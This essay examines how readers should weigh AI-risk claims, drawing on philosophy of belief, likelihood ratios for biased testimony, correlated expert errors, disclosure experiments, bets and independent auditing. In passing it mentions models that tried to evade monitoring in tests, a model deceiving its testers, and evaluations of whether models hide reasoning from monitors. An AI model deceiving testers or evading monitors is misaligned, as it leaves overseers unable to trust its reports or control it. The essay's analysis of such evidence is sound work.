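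Most statements about AI risk combine arguments that readers can assess for themselves with reports they have to take on trust. Roman Yampolskiy's argument that nobody could control a superintelligence for a century is as good or bad as its premises, whoever pays him. But when a company reports that its model tried to evade monitoring in 3% of tests, readers have to trust that the company ran the tests as described and didn't leave out others.

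### Beliefs that come from upbringing or company

People can also ask this question about their own beliefs. The philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist community in Montreal and kept its egalitarian politics. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), he imagined identical twins raised apart, one Presbyterian and the other Catholic. When they meet, each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. Cohen thought they should still be troubled that each would almost certainly hold the other's faith if they had swapped homes.

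In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask whether a statement was analytic, meaning true because of what its words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), or synthetic, meaning true because of how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, denied that anyone could sort truths this way. Cohen studied Quine's arguments closely and rejected them. But most philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard agreed with Quine, and Cohen couldn't believe that was a coincidence.

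Cohen turned the worry into an argument that many people's beliefs are irrational. You have no good reason to prefer your belief to a rival one if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than your opponent's, and many people can see that their grounds are no better and that only their upbringing explains the difference. Cohen was unsure whether the argument was sound, but he couldn't easily say what was wrong with it. He rejected the reply that members of a community know a deeper case for its view than outsiders do, because the outsiders probably know an equally deep case for theirs. In the disagreement over AI risk, a LessWrong reader can complain that professors have read only a summary of the case for AI catastrophe, and a professor can complain that the reader has never built a neural network.

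The worry doesn't apply to every belief that people learned at home. Someone brought up to think the earth is round might have thought it was flat if she had grown up in another family, but she can point to overwhelming evidence that it's round.

In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) replied to this kind of argument by distinguishing what causes a belief from the grounds that might justify it. He argued that discovering a cause such as upbringing is troubling only because it reveals that other intelligent people disagree. If he is right, a safety researcher who already knows that many professors disagree with her gains no further reason for doubt by noticing that her friends agree with her. White also warned against demanding independent proof that one's own reasoning is reliable, because nobody could meet that standard for everything they believe.

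Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, thinks that learning what influenced a belief can matter even when nobody disagrees with it. She imagines someone who reads data on pet therapy in an experiment and leaves convinced that it works. The experimenters later tell her that they used hidden images to push half of the participants towards that conclusion, and that everyone in that half accepted it. She can't use her belief that pet therapy works to conclude that she was in the other half. She needs a reason that depends on neither that belief nor the data that convinced her. Vavova puts the chance that she was manipulated at 50%, but a convinced participant should put it higher. If only half of the others were convinced, two-thirds of the convinced participants had seen the hidden images.

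Vavova concludes that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have a good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Without such a reason, they needn't revise their beliefs, which avoids the general scepticism that worried White. Cohen did have such a reason, because he thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, yet one of them was apparently leading its students astray, and his only reason for thinking it was Harvard was his opinion about the distinction itself. He could have worried less if he had known, for instance, that Quine was charismatic and his Oxford counterpart, A. J. Ayer, was a bore, since Harvard's students would then have been more likely to fall under a guru's influence.

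Some philosophers also argue that people can keep their beliefs because two people with different priors can rationally disagree about the same evidence. Vavova replies that either person could still discover that she has broken her own standards. For example, a researcher who prides herself on checking the methods of every experiment might notice that she checks only the experiments with reassuring results.

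If a safety researcher in Berkeley would probably have become a sceptic in a university department, she is in much the same position as Cohen. To keep her confidence, she needs some reason besides the arguments she learned in Berkeley to trust Berkeley over the department on this question. Forecasting records are one independent test. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, which gives each side some reason to move towards the other. But the AI experts predicted AI progress better, so the superforecasters should move more on how fast it will come. An employee who has watched an unreleased model deceive its testers is more like the person who can prove that the earth is round. If someone was worried before she joined a safety group, joining can't be what first convinced her.

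Vavova gives no general rule for how far to move, and different rules can give very different results. Suppose a member of the worried group from the 2023 debate, who puts the risk at 20%, and a member of the sceptical group, who puts it at 0.12%, decide that they are equally reliable and agree to meet halfway. Averaging their probabilities gives about 10%, but averaging the logarithms of their odds, which treats every doubling of the odds as an equal step, gives 1.7%.

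### Testimony from people with a stake

For somebody else's say-so, the likelihood ratio gives a more definite answer. Take a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and hears a warning from someone who would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, so the reader's estimate barely rises. Other sources deserve more attention, and silence can be informative too:

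| Source | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Reader's estimate after a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns almost regardless | 90% | 80% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Warns mainly when there is danger | 90% | 20% | 19% | 0.7% |
| Has something to lose by warning | 50% | 5% | 34% | 2.7% |

The reluctant source would keep quiet about half of all real dangers, but its warning is the strongest evidence because it so rarely gives a false one. A motive affects the weight of a warning only by changing how likely the source is to give one when the danger is real and when it isn't.

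Someone whose income and friendships depend on AI being dangerous probably belongs near the top row when she says that it is, but she deserves more attention when she says that a particular danger has shrunk. The reverse applies to a scholar who has spent years attacking the safety movement. A reader learns little from her dismissals of AI risk, but she would belong in the bottom row if she said she now feared extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are also close to that row, since their warnings cast doubt on their life's work.

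An executive's reassurance also changes the reader's estimate very little. If he would call AI safe 95% of the time when it is and 85% of the time when it isn't, hearing him say so lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that it is unsafe from 5% to 4.5%. His warnings are harder to classify, because they belong in the bottom row if they frighten customers and in the top row if they attract investors.

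Jacob Coxon's resignation shows why sincerity isn't enough. The Anthropic shares he gave up seem to put him in the bottom row, which would put the reader's estimate at 34%. But if he joined already convinced of the danger, as Ben Goertzel argued, and would have resigned whatever he found, he belongs in the top row, at 5.6%, even though he was sincere.

All these probabilities are guesses, and a reader can choose them to suit what she already thinks. Checking the source's track record gives some protection against that. If nine of someone's ten warnings about AI came to nothing, the chance of a false warning is clearly high, though failed predictions about current products are only a rough guide to that person's judgment about extinction risk.

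### Counting heads in a close community

People often cite how many experts are worried, or how many aren't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe when such counts can be trusted. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a group's average judgement gets closer to the truth as the group grows, provided that each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are uncorrelated. Members of a community who read the same forum and learned from the same teachers are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

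A standard formula converts such a group into an equivalent number of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula is based on how much averaging reduces random error. With independent errors, the variance of the average is 1/n of one person's variance. With correlated errors, it falls only to (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n of one person's variance, because averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If r is 0.3, 100 experts count as about three independent ones, and so would a thousand, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

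The groups in the AI dispute differ greatly in size, but that hardly affects the result unless r is very small:

| Group | People | Effective number if r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side of the 2023 debate | 11 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Safety leaders at the 2026 summit | 59 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Machine-learning researchers in Grace's 2023 survey | 2,778 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

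If r, the correlation within each group, were the same for every group, the 2,778 researchers would deserve hardly more weight than the 59 summit attendees. A critic would say that safety leaders are a closer group. If r were 0.5 for the summit attendees and 0.1 for the researchers, the summit would count as two independent people and the survey as ten. But machine-learning researchers also share textbooks, conferences and corporate sponsors, and superforecasters share the habit of starting from how often similar things have happened.

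Nobody has measured r, the correlation between people's errors, for estimates of extinction. Agreement alone doesn't reveal it, since two doctors may both say that a leg is broken because it is. Researchers can measure r only on questions with known answers. In the 2022 tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters gave low probabilities to the progress that AI then made, which suggests that the two groups share some errors.

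Shared errors also reduce how much several warnings should move a reader. Ten independent warnings with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise her estimate from 5% to 75%. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3, the ten count as only 2.7 independent warnings, and her estimate should rise to only about 14%. For the same reason, an outsider as skilled as each of the 100 experts, but whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would deserve nearly a quarter of the total weight. A community can keep some of this independence by having members write down their estimates before discussing them.

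Bostrom and colleagues also point out that even if nobody in a group is biased, the highest estimate tends to be too high, and more so in larger groups. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of five estimates is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the truth, and the highest of 100 is about 2.5 above. The lowest is too low by the same amount. So a journalist who calls the most frightened safety researcher and the most dismissive professor will probably hear from two people who are further from the truth than their colleagues.

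### Does disclosure help?

Shazeda Ahmed wants AI researchers to disclose their funding, and most professions ask for something similar. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse.

Cain describes one of their experiments in detail in his dissertation. In it, 147 students either guessed the value of jars of coins or advised those who did. Advisers examined each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate, but others earned more when the estimators guessed high. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

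| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Average advice | Advice compared with the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High guesses, without disclosure | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| High guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Estimators who knew about the conflict didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than estimators who didn't know, and their advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount the advice, and because, having warned listeners, they may feel less obliged to be fair.

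Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice, one with prizes worth less than half the other's. Some advisers gained only if the chooser took the worse die. Among people advised to take it, 52% did so when the adviser hid the conflict of interest and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. People told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but refusing it would have felt like calling the adviser corrupt. They resisted better when they chose in private or had time to think.

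Not every experiment agrees. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports an experiment in which disclosure made no difference. In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when listeners could punish bad advisers or see how earlier advice had turned out. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these favourable results apply widely. Advisers in those experiments often knew the range that contained the right answer and gave advice outside it, so listeners could catch them lying. Most biased doctors, however, believe what they tell their patients. Most people who estimate AI risk probably believe their estimates too, and nobody can prove that 0.1% or 50% is outside the possible range.

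Someone who reads a paper on AI risk at home can ignore it without offending anyone, so the pressure in the dice experiment mostly disappears. A senator sitting across from an AI executive is closer to the situation in the experiment. According to *Nothing to Declare*, disclosure works better when people can avoid a conflict of interest, because having to disclose it may deter them from accepting it. An independent evaluator can refuse money from AI companies and advertise the fact, but an Anthropic engineer can't easily refuse a salary.

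### Paying critics and making bets

A funder can also pay people to challenge its own assumptions. In March 2023, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) announced that Open Philanthropy would give $225,000 in prizes for essays that influenced its views on how likely human-level AI was by 2043, or on how likely such AI was to escape control and cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 entries. The six winners included essays arguing that AI is unlikely to become deceptive by default and that an AI trained to imitate people would probably be safe.

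The foundation called the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the 2022 tournament the best recent challenge to its own views on AI, and gave the institute another $75,000 for it. The foundation had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future work. The institute had therefore published evidence that was awkward for a donor worried about AI, while expecting millions of dollars from that donor.

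The prizes apparently did little to change views at Open Philanthropy. When a reader asked about the contest's effect, Schukraft replied that even the judges' views hadn't moved "a ton". He added that a contest for the best challenges was bound to reward sceptical essays. The judges may have weighed the essays fairly and found them unconvincing, or they may have admired them without taking them seriously. Publishing each judge's estimates before and after reading would make a future contest much more informative, especially if some of the judges came from outside the movement.

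Public bets cost people money if they are wrong, but extinction is hard to bet on because nobody could collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not destroyed the world by 2030. This was effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Banks can't collect after extinction either, so anyone who could borrow at a lower rate should have preferred a bank loan, whatever probability they gave it. The bet is therefore weak evidence of how likely either man thought extinction was.

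One of the first-prize essays in Open Philanthropy's contest treats financial markets as a much larger bet. People who expect to be dead or extremely rich within a few decades have little reason to save, so if investors believed that AI would soon bring either result, interest rates should have been higher. This evidence doesn't depend on what a few commentators say, but it doesn't show whether investors have rejected the idea or never considered it.

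Bets on the cruxes due to be settled by 2030 would at least pay out, but participants in the 2023 debate expected even the best of those cruxes to close little of the gap. The stakes are also usually too small to offset a person's career interests. An engineer with $5 million in her AI company's shares would barely offset that interest with a $1,000 bet against the company.

### Money without a stake

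Adversarial collaboration brings together people with opposing interests so that they balance each other. Independent funding is meant to remove those interests, but a funder with no stake in AI risk is hard to find. Governments want economic growth and military strength, the foundations behind Humanity AI have their own priorities, and even the institute that ran the forecasting tournament relies on funding from Open Philanthropy.

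Keeping the payer from choosing who does the work may be more practical. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

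AI companies could pay into a similar pool, and a regulator could assign evaluators to their models at random. Evaluators would then have no reason to compete for business by being lenient, as Charlie Bullock feared they would under Anthropic's draft bill. But Duflo's team changed several things at once, so the rechecks may have mattered as much as the change in funding. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model helps people make a bioweapon or hides its reasoning from monitors, but it can't recheck a forecast that humanity has a 10% chance of dying out by 2100. Independent funding would therefore do more to make the tests reliable than to settle what they imply about extinction.
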